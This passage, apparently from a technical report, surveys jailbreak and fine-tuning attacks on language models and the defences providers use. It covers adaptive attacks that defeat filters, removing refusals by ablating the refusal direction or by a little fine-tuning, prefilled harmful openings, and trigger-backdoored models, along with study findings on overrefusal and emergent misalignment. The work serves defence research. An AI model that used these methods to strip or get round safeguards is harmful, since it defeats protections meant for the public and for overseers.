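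Many published defences have faced much weaker tests than these. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each one. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. The rate rose from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time. The most resistant of the four filters in the study let 71% of attacks succeed. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in a competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

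These results don't carry over directly to a hosted chat model. Only two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the rest deal mostly with prompt injection. The filters were mainly small classifiers, and the automated attack received their confidence scores, which a provider can keep secret. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave themselves ample computing power, and nobody could ban them. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

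The study does establish that a low success rate against a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence for any defence. That criticism applies to the 2025 automated test of Anthropic's lenient classifiers, but much less to the bounties, where people could study the system and change their approach.

Zhang and colleagues found similar failures in HiddenDetect, a jailbreak detector that looks for signs of refusal in a model's activations. An attacker who knew the detector and could read the weights jailbroke the model undetected in 78% of attempts on one small open model and 90% on another. The detector that Zhang and colleagues built caught 85% of adaptive attacks on one model. Customers of a hosted model can't read its weights, so most hosts would face weaker attacks than these. But the limit on false alarms was loose, since detectors could flag 5% of harmless prompts, a hundred times the share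 of live traffic that Anthropic's final version refused.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that adaptive attacks on web-browsing agents succeeded about 92% of the time on average against 21 defence set-ups.

### How long experts need

When every sufficiently determined expert can break a provider's defences, the time they need is a more informative measure than their success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse to the older model, but more than 7 hours to develop their own for the newer one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Even so, by the time of the report it had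 found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The seven-hour figure is for one of the best-defended topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of the institute's testing team, puts the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Providers have aimed some of their filters only at biology, and the institute says a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block without hurting honest customers. A model's general ability makes little difference to its resistance to attack. In the institute's comparison, scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute credits improved resistance to the effort that companies put into their safeguards.

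In 2026 the institute tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused malicious hacking requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every request in the test, including tasks with many steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also says it took six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

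According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's safety documentation states that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The topics differ and each figure comes from a single test, so the change from seven hours to six does not establish a decline. The GPT-5.6 results and the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues are both consistent with a model that resists cheap attacks but can be broken by skilled people. The leaderboard search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. But that toolkit recombines known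 techniques, and the leaderboard's makers held some attacks back and warn that their result does not certify safety. The institute's experts could invent new attacks, and they were testing versions that OpenAI had not yet finished patching.

### What the logs reveal

A successful attack can still be easy to notice. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, presents an automated attack that needs only ordinary customer access and got past both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter. Against Anthropic's classifiers it cost about $330, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. But the attack took 660,000 requests against the classifiers and 800,000 against GPT-5's filter, and many of them raised alarms.

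A provider can use that pattern when it reviews its logs, but not in a filter that handles requests one at a time. Suppose that a filter flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, as Anthropic's final version did, and that ten requests in a million are real attacks. A million requests then produce about 500 flags, and at most ten of those are real attacks, so a single flag is a poor reason to ban anyone.

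Repeated flags are much better evidence of an attack than a single flag. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests raises half a flag on average, and if the flags are independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 6,000. If an attacker went to the trouble of opening 1,000 accounts and spread 660,000 requests over them, and only one request in a hundred raised a flag, each account would still collect six or seven flags on average.

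In practice, flags aren't independent, because some customers work on sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' false alarms rose more for questions about chemistry. A toxicologist could collect five flags in a week of legitimate work, so a person has to read the conversations before banning the account.

Log review can also miss an attack that raises no alarm. But the provider keeps conversations for as long as its retention rules allow, so if it learns of the attack later, it can search them for the technique and find out who used it and what they obtained.

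### Different safeguards for different customers

Because F can depend on the account, a provider can serve the same weights under different safeguards. Sharma and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared the layers, turning filters on and off without changing the guarded model. A commercial provider might apply every filter to the public but give a vetted vaccine laboratory a version that answers detailed questions about viruses. The provider could then set strict filters for everyone else with less concern about false alarms, because the people those filters would hinder most have another way to get help.

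A provider can also restrict access to the whole model. The Decoder notes that when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, anyone could use it through ChatGPT or the API, while Anthropic was limiting its comparably capable Claude Mythos to a small group. Restricting access gives outsiders fewer chances to look for jailbreaks and leaves the provider fewer accounts to watch. But the provider has to vet everyone it admits, and anyone who steals an account or obtains one dishonestly faces weaker safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute warns that interfaces without some of the usual safeguards may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

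The bluntest defense is to withdraw the model from everyone. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak, limited to a narrow range of hacking requests, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 for all customers, including honest ones, within days of its launch.

### Repairable, but not solved

No provider can yet show that its defences will hold against every prompt. Shi and colleagues note that formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, and that practical defences work by making attacks harder and more expensive. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can reveal that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is sound. Universal jailbreaks were found in every system that the UK AI Security Institute had tested by the end of 2025, and again in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

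A host can repair it, and how much that is worth depends on speed. Suppose that an attacker needs an average time A to find a new universal jailbreak after each patch, and that the provider needs an average time R to discover and patch it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

exposure = R / (A + R)

If A rises from 10 minutes to 7 hours, the institute's two figures, and the provider patches within a day, exposure falls only from 99% to 77%, although the attacker's task takes about 40 times longer. If the provider patches within an hour, exposure falls from 86% to about 13%. Stronger filters therefore reduce exposure much more when the provider also patches quickly.

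These figures assume an attacker who has the institute's skill, works without pause and starts from nothing after every patch. Most attackers are slower, which lowers exposure, but real patches can leave close variants of an attack working, which raises it. The formula also measures time, not harm. Like monitoring, repair works best against long projects, and an attacker who needs only one or two answers may get them before the patch arrives.

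## Why a small amount of training removes refusals

The argument that models are harder to defend when attackers have more access to them depends mostly on refusals being easy to remove. Experiments in 2023 showed that a small amount of training can remove them, and researchers have since proposed several explanations.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and ran the fine-tuning themselves for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used datasets of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and trained on each dataset five times over. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of misuse, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that got the worst rating.

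| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama 2 on the same ten examples took five weight updates. The developers had used thousands or millions of data points to make these models safe.

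Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions with helpful answers, and a company might use either with no bad intent. One pass of training on either collection weakened refusals much less than training on the harmful examples did, but it still multiplied the rate of harmful replies. Harmful replies generally became more common when the team used larger training steps or smaller batches of examples than the official settings. The weakened models also complied more often with requests in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others.

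### The opening words of a reply

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers suspected that refusal training had changed little beyond these opening words.

To check, they compared chat models with the base models that their developers had started from. They took harmful answers to the 330 requests and fed them to both models one token at a time. At each position k they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were:

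D(k) = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over every possible next token v

Here p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, and q(v) is the base model's. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

In an invented case with only two possible tokens, one starts a refusal and the other starts an answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.2. If, later in the reply, the chat model gives 0.5 and 0.5 and the base model gives 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence is only about 0.005. The divergence measured for Llama 2 and for Google's Gemma was likewise much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would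 have.

The reverse test gave a matching result. The Llama 2 base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a sentence that starts with an apology usually continues.

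Qi and Panda's team trace this to the training data. People who write example replies have no reason to write one that begins with harmful instructions and ends in a refusal. Training on ratings of the model's own replies doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to rate.

The probability of a whole harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

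P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x and the first token)

In an invented example, refusal training cuts the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The reply's probability falls from 0.72 to 0.0008, so the model looks safe in tests, but fine-tuning only has to restore the first factor. Training also pushes hardest on the tokens the model predicts worst. The penalty for a token is −log of its probability, which is 6.9 for a first token with probability 0.001 but only 0.22 for a later token with probability 0.8.

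When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the penalties and the resulting changes were largest at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The same account also applies to several prompt attacks. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the unmodified chat model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Repeating a request many times can work for a similar reason, because an occasional reply starts without a refusal by chance.

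The shallowness comes from how developers train their models, and they can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment (2026)* reports a staged training method that nearly tripled the suppression of harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with a standard method. But shallowness can't fully explain why fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and Panda's team also trained a version of Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings. It resisted supplied openings far better, but fine-tuning on harmful data still removed its refusals.

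### A direction in the activations

A model's internal activations determine the opening words of its response. At any point in the network, these activations form a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as coordinates in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended on a single direction in the model's activations. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Abliteration removes the direction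 permanently and needs no examples of harmful answers.

If refusal depends on such a small part of the model's computation, a small change to the weights can plausibly disable it. But even the original results showed that this explanation was incomplete. An edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it was given its developer's standard one. The edited model could still refuse when its instructions called for it.

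Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models (2026)* compared 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to those for tasks a model can't do, and found a distinct direction for each. Removing a direction left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese (2026)* summarises 2025 work by two other groups. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a model's recognition that a request is harmful from its decision to refuse. According to the second finding, a jailbroken model may still recognise that a request is harmful while it answers.

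*Any-Depth Alignment (2025)* found something similar partway through replies. As a harmful reply got longer, the model's activations showed more clearly that the content was harmful, although researchers could read this signal well only after inserting one of the markers that normally open the model's turn. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when its activations contain the information that the answer is harmful.

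The edit shows that refusals depend on this direction, or a few like it. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals in the same way, or explain why harmless data would disturb the direction.

### A wrapper over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does to a model's existing abilities. They used very small models whose abilities they could control. They trained one model to count letters, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

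That appears to be what the model learned. Its answers suggested that it had lost the ability to count a's, but the researchers could still read the correct count from its intermediate activations. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the ability returned. They call the added piece a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an ability that remains. On this view, refusal training is also a wrapper, and later fine-tuning can remove it without rebuilding anything underneath.

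The wrapper account predicts that knowledge survives refusal training, but not how much fine-tuning will remove a given wrapper or which datasets will remove it. The evidence also comes from small models trained to count letters or write children's stories. A model with billions of parameters may not have a wrapper that can be isolated by deleting a dozen neurons.

The three accounts fit together reasonably well because they describe different aspects of refusal training. Qi and Panda's team found where in the reply it takes effect, Arditi's team found what refusal depends on inside the network, and Jain's team described what happens to the model's underlying abilities. In all three accounts, refusal training changes whether the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge intact.

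In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, extra refusal training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. At each layer, they compared the scores of the most likely refusal word and the most likely compliant word as the model began its reply. After the fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

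The team then copied the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance. This is weaker evidence about where the change started than it may seem. The model does almost no further computation between the last layer and the choice of a word, so copying those activations would transfer most of the behaviour wherever in the network the change had started.

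The refusals also came back easily, which is more telling. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without any change to the weights, starting the reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the most heavily trained version of the model, though in another version it left the rate at 34.9%. An apology adds no knowledge about which requests are harmful, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge.

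### Changing a few numbers

If refusals depend on so little of the network, an attacker shouldn't need to retrain all of it. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The width of B, which equals the height of A, is the rank. It limits how many independent directions the correction can affect.

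A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in small models, contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original count. Correcting four such matrices in each layer of a 32-layer model would take about 8.4 million numbers. Stored at two bytes each, they would fill a file of about 17 megabytes, small enough to attach to an email.

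Training fewer numbers takes less memory, because the training program stores extra information about every weight it adjusts. Restricting the change to a few directions limits what the model can learn, but it does little to prevent the removal of refusals. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals in several models with an edit of rank 1, the lowest rank a change can have.

Low-rank fine-tuning can be a safeguard for people who mean no harm. Guo's team compared it, at rank 32, with fine-tuning every weight, using only harmless training data. The table shows attack success rates for the standard Llama model and for two versions that the team had given extra refusal training.

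| Model version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, low-rank | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| With 256 refusal examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 refusal examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The most alarming figures, in the columns for all weights, partly reflect broken models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the standard model's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25%, so a company would probably discard that last model before deploying it. The low-rank version still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples, so it would pass an ordinary quality check while complying with 44.8% of harmful requests. The standard version of Qwen2.5-7B,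 the other model in the study, complied with only 9.1% after the same low-rank training.

### Unlocking knowledge and teaching it

In the 2023 experiments, the 330 test requests did not overlap with the ten training examples. Ten examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of requests on other subjects, so the information in GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers must have come from its earlier training. Fine-tuning led the model to give answers it could already produce.

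Removing refusals takes much less training data than teaching a model new facts. Refusal is one behaviour that applies across many subjects, so training on examples about fraud can also weaken refusals about malware. But learning the boiling point of one compound doesn't teach a model the boiling point of another, so each missing fact has to be in the training data or follow from something that is. An attacker who wants to add knowledge also has to find this material and check that it is right.

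Jain and colleagues measured the difference on a small scale. They trained models to write short stories, some of which had a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models to avoid twists. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. In two of the fine-tuned models, only 12% of stories still had twists, the same share as in the control. The team then trained all of them to write twists:

| Training steps | Twists removed earlier, first model | Twists removed earlier, second model | Never saw a twist |
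|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The second model reached 81% within 300 steps, while the control needed up to 3,000. Both models looked equally incapable at the start, so a test of behaviour alone could not have distinguished them. The percentages are noisy (one of the team's other models went from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300), and a plot twist is much simpler to learn than laboratory chemistry. The gap could well be larger for a subject made up of many separate facts.

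In intermediate cases, a model may know the individual steps of a task but be poor at combining them. Fine-tuning would then give it practice more than new information. Removing its refusals would make it comply, but its help would be mediocre.

### How harmless data does damage

Harmful examples weaken refusals because they reward the model for complying. Harmless examples contain nothing to refuse, and one common explanation for why they also weaken refusals is that a few unusual ones happen to push the weights against the refusal training. Guo's team tested this by picking the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with the refusal training. For the version of Llama with 256 refusal examples, the attack success rate was 54.2% after training on these, compared with 83.0% for a random 100. Conflicting examples made the damage worse, but more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded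 without them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation. They start from the observation that a model's safety seems to depend on a small part of its weights. In an earlier study that they cite, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safeguards, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. For a small change Δw to the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

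loss ≈ ½ × Δwᵀ F Δw

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change to the weights in each direction. If only d of the n directions strongly affect the predictions, about d/n of a random change's squared length lies in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 8 million. By this reasoning, training a model to tutor mathematics should almost never affect its refusals.

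Springer's team argue that the reasoning fails because training follows a curved path. The first steps may avoid the sensitive directions entirely, but as the weights change, the direction of steepest improvement on the new task also changes and can turn towards them. If it does, the distance the weights move in the sensitive directions grows with the square of the training time t. The loss of safety depends on the square of that distance, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴. At that rate, a drop in safety too small to notice after 5 steps would be 256 times larger after 20, which could look like a sudden collapse.

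The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model must match its developer's intentions perfectly before fine-tuning, and the result holds only for an early stretch of training. The proof also assumes that the training path bends towards the sensitive directions, so the theory applies to a real dataset only if training on it does this. When Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", they mean under these conditions.

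The main experiments, on two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, confirmed that a few directions dominate, but they didn't test the fourth-power law. The team also scored seven fine-tuning runs by how far the weights had moved in the sensitive directions. When they trained every weight, the score separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. The score wasn't reliable for low-rank fine-tuning, so it can't yet serve as a general warning.

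Guo's team used the same matrix F and also found that a few directions dominate. But in their measurements, refusal training had made the model about a hundred times less sensitive along the most sensitive direction in most layers. Fine-tuning on harmless data then raised the sensitivity again near the output, by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer. Springer's team, by contrast, treat safe behaviour as sharply sensitive from the start. Both studies used small models, and neither shows which description would hold for a leading one.

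Harmless fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. Li and colleagues call a shift in either direction "safety alignment drift". A company that checks its new model only for harmful replies would miss the excess refusals.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects far from the training data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

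Fine-tuning can make a model harmful even when the training data contains none of the openly harmful requests that a safety test would use. Springer's team trained models on two such datasets of bad advice, one medical and one financial. On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the models became about as harmful as those trained on explicitly harmful data. Qi and colleagues had found something related in 2023, using ten examples that contained no harmful content but trained the model to put obedience first. The share of worst-rated replies rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2. In both studies, the damage came from a pattern the examples shared, and somebody could read every example without finding a request for a weapon or a virus.

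The model matters as well as the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but affects some test questions more than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning. Li's team tested several kinds of fine-tuning attack and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with its size. A dataset that barely affects one model's safeguards may therefore weaken another's.

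## Defending a fine-tuning service

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can't tell from a dataset alone what it will do to a model's safeguards. But the customer supplies only the data and a few settings, and the company does the rest. If T stands for the training process, the company computes

w′ = T(w, data, settings)

and keeps w′ on its own servers. The customer gets F(a, x, f(x; w′)), where F is again the provider's filters and a is the customer's account. The provider can therefore screen the data, limit T, test w′ before anyone uses it, filter the replies and review the account.

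### Screening the data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks on Azure, a cloud service where customers can fine-tune some of OpenAI's models. Before training starts, an automatic check searches the dataset for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails. The customer gets a message naming the categories found and pays nothing. Customers can't change the severity thresholds, even if they have set up their own filters for other purposes.

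Providers can screen training data before spending anything on training, which should stop the crudest attacks, such as a file full of openly violent requests and answers. What screening catches depends on its list of categories. A filter that checks only for violence, sex, hate and self-harm can miss instructions for fraud or for breaking into a computer. When Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services for *Jailbreak-Tuning*, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened training data for harmful content, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

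A longer list of categories wouldn't help with examples that look harmless. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that filtering doesn't stop data that isn't overtly harmful but still weakens a model's safeguards, as bad medical and financial advice did in the experiments by Springer's team. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking each training example or reply by itself cannot rule out misuse.

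A provider can also screen data by reading the model's activations as it processes each example. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes a linear probe for this, the same kind of detector as in Anthropic's latest filters. The probe gives a probability of harm, so a provider might reject datasets that score above a threshold and send those in a band below it for further review. Human review suits fine-tuning better than chat because a chat user expects a reply within seconds. The fine-tuning jobs that Murphy and colleagues ran on hosted models took between 1.5 and 4 hours, so a customer can wait a little longer while a person looks at the data.

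### Limits on training

The provider also decides which models, methods and settings to offer. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists three GPT-4.1 models and requires at least ten examples. That minimum offers no protection, since ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023.

A cap on training could do more. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested defences for fine-tuning services by training on a mix of harmless and harmful examples for many passes through the data. Some defences failed as early as the fifth pass, while the paper's own method held for 50. Anyone with downloaded weights can run as many passes as they like, but a provider that knows its defence fails at the fifth pass can refuse to run more than four. The cap has to cover all of a customer's jobs together, because some services, such as OpenAI's, let customers start a job from a model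 they have already fine-tuned.

Caps on training can get in the way of honest customers, whose tasks may need more training than the cap allows. They are also a weak defence by themselves. In 2023, five weight updates were enough to seriously damage Llama 2's refusals, and a cap below five would leave little room for useful fine-tuning.

### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, propaganda, sensitive data and "illicit", which covers advice on committing crimes. If the model's answers miss the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and blocks it if the rate of harmful replies is too high. Microsoft records only whether the model passed, which protects customers' data but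 leaves investigators with less evidence if they later suspect misuse.

These tests measure what the training did, so they can catch a harmless-looking dataset that passed data screening, or a customer who weakened the safeguards by accident. But a fixed set of questions can miss a model that an attacker has trained to behave badly only when a request takes a particular form, because a standard test won't use that form. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) found in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that several maliciously trained models looked fairly safe on a standard test but severely unsafe when the same questions were put in the attacker's form.

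The failure messages help honest customers fix their data, but an attacker can also use them to see which category to work on. Models also sometimes fail the tests for no clear reason. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety tests after training on a dataset that had passed before with the same settings. The data consisted of requests for data analysis and plans for carrying them out. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to keep the problem from happening again.

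### Filters and accounts

A fine-tuned model that passes its tests still runs on the provider's servers, behind whatever filters the provider uses for its other models. The filters matter more for a fine-tuned model because its own refusals may be gone. In *Illusory Safety*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning and very few afterwards. The models' StrongREJECT harmfulness scores all rose from 6% or less to more than 80%.

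All three models date from 2024 and are well behind the current ones. The group's fuller paper extended the finding to GPT-4.1, which belongs to the only model family that OpenAI's guide still lists. The group calls this kind of attack, which combines fine-tuning with an adversarial prompt, jailbreak-tuning. Murphy and colleagues also checked whether the attack damaged general ability in four of OpenAI's models. Three scored about as well on MMLU as before, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse, so the attack may carry little or no jailbreak tax, meaning the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause.

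Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped the attacks they used, but they knew of no defence that guaranteed any level of safety against sophisticated attacks.

Some filters work only for a provider that has the weights from before and after the training. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes one that looks at the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. When a request comes in, the monitor measures how closely the model's activations h line up with such a direction v:

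cos(h, v) = h · v / (|h| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The monitor uses ordinary conversations to set a normal range and flags any request outside it. It caught between 93% and 100% of the requests that used a planted trigger on first encounter, with a false alarm rate below 1%. As with chat filters, the provider would still have to look for patterns in the flags before acting on them.

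Account review can draw on more evidence for fine-tuning than for chat. A reviewer can see each dataset a customer has uploaded, the jobs that failed and the questions the customer later asked the finished model. One failed job means little, and even repeated failures can be innocent, since a customer who resubmits the same unusual dataset will probably fail each time. A customer whose datasets fail in a new category each time deserves a closer look. Review is weakest against an attacker who submits one clean-looking job from a new account and asks the resulting model only a few questions.

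OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the safeguards the company applies itself. It also recommends that customers add their own moderation and human oversight, which protects the public from customers' honest mistakes but not from their deliberate misuse.

### Changing the training itself

All of the checks so far require the provider to decide whether something is harmful. A provider can avoid that decision by changing the training for every customer so that it does less damage whatever the data contain. The difficulty, according to *Antibody* (2026), is limiting harmful training without making the model worse at the harmless task the customer is paying for.

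One way is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. The training program then minimises

loss = L_customer + λ × L_safety

where L_safety is the penalty for failing to refuse a set of harmful requests and λ sets how much it counts. Any update that improves the customer's task by weakening refusals now increases the second term, and training pulls the weights back. Adding 100 refusals to a dataset of 1,000 examples makes each pass about 10% longer. If λ is too large, the model may start to refuse the customer's legitimate requests, and if it is too small, a dataset with many harmful examples will outweigh it.

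The provider can also change how much each of the customer's examples counts. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes the Bayesian data scheduler, which weights examples during training by how likely they are to be safe. If 100 of 1,000 examples are harmful and each of those gets a weight of 0.05, together they influence the training about as much as five ordinary examples. Unlike a filter, the method doesn't need a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable examples, but it still needs some sign that an example is unsafe, so one that looks entirely harmless will keep its full weight.

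Another approach protects the opening words of a reply, where refusal training has most of its effect. The provider adds a penalty for each of the first K tokens:

loss = L_customer + λ × Σ D(k), summed over k = 1 to K

D(k) is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the original chat model and the one in training. If training lowers the probability that a reply opens with a refusal from 0.99 to 0.9, the divergence is only about 0.07, compared with about 2.2 for a fall to 0.1. The constraint therefore allows small changes to the opening of a reply but heavily penalizes large ones, and it leaves the model free to learn in the rest of the reply. Qi and Panda's team, who measured how shallow refusals are, proposed a constraint of this sort.

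Many ordinary fine-tuning tasks change how a reply begins, such as training a model to give every answer as a table or a piece of code, and the penalty slows that training down. It also gives less protection against attacks that leave the opening alone and change what follows. Egler and colleagues included one such attack in their tests. The method in *Safety Anchor* also works during training, but it depends on a set of reference inputs, or anchors, that the provider keeps.

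If fine-tuning has already damaged the model, the provider can repair it before serving it, most simply with a short round of extra refusal training. In the experiments by Guo's team, this took safety examples amounting to only 1% of the larger harmless dataset, few enough to apply the repair to every job. But the damage in those experiments was accidental, and a deliberate attacker may have trained the model in a way that is harder to undo.

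The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes Antidote, a method for repairing a model without retraining it. Antidote scores each weight by its importance to harmful output and removes the highest-scoring ones. According to the survey, this restores the model's safeguards with little loss of usefulness.

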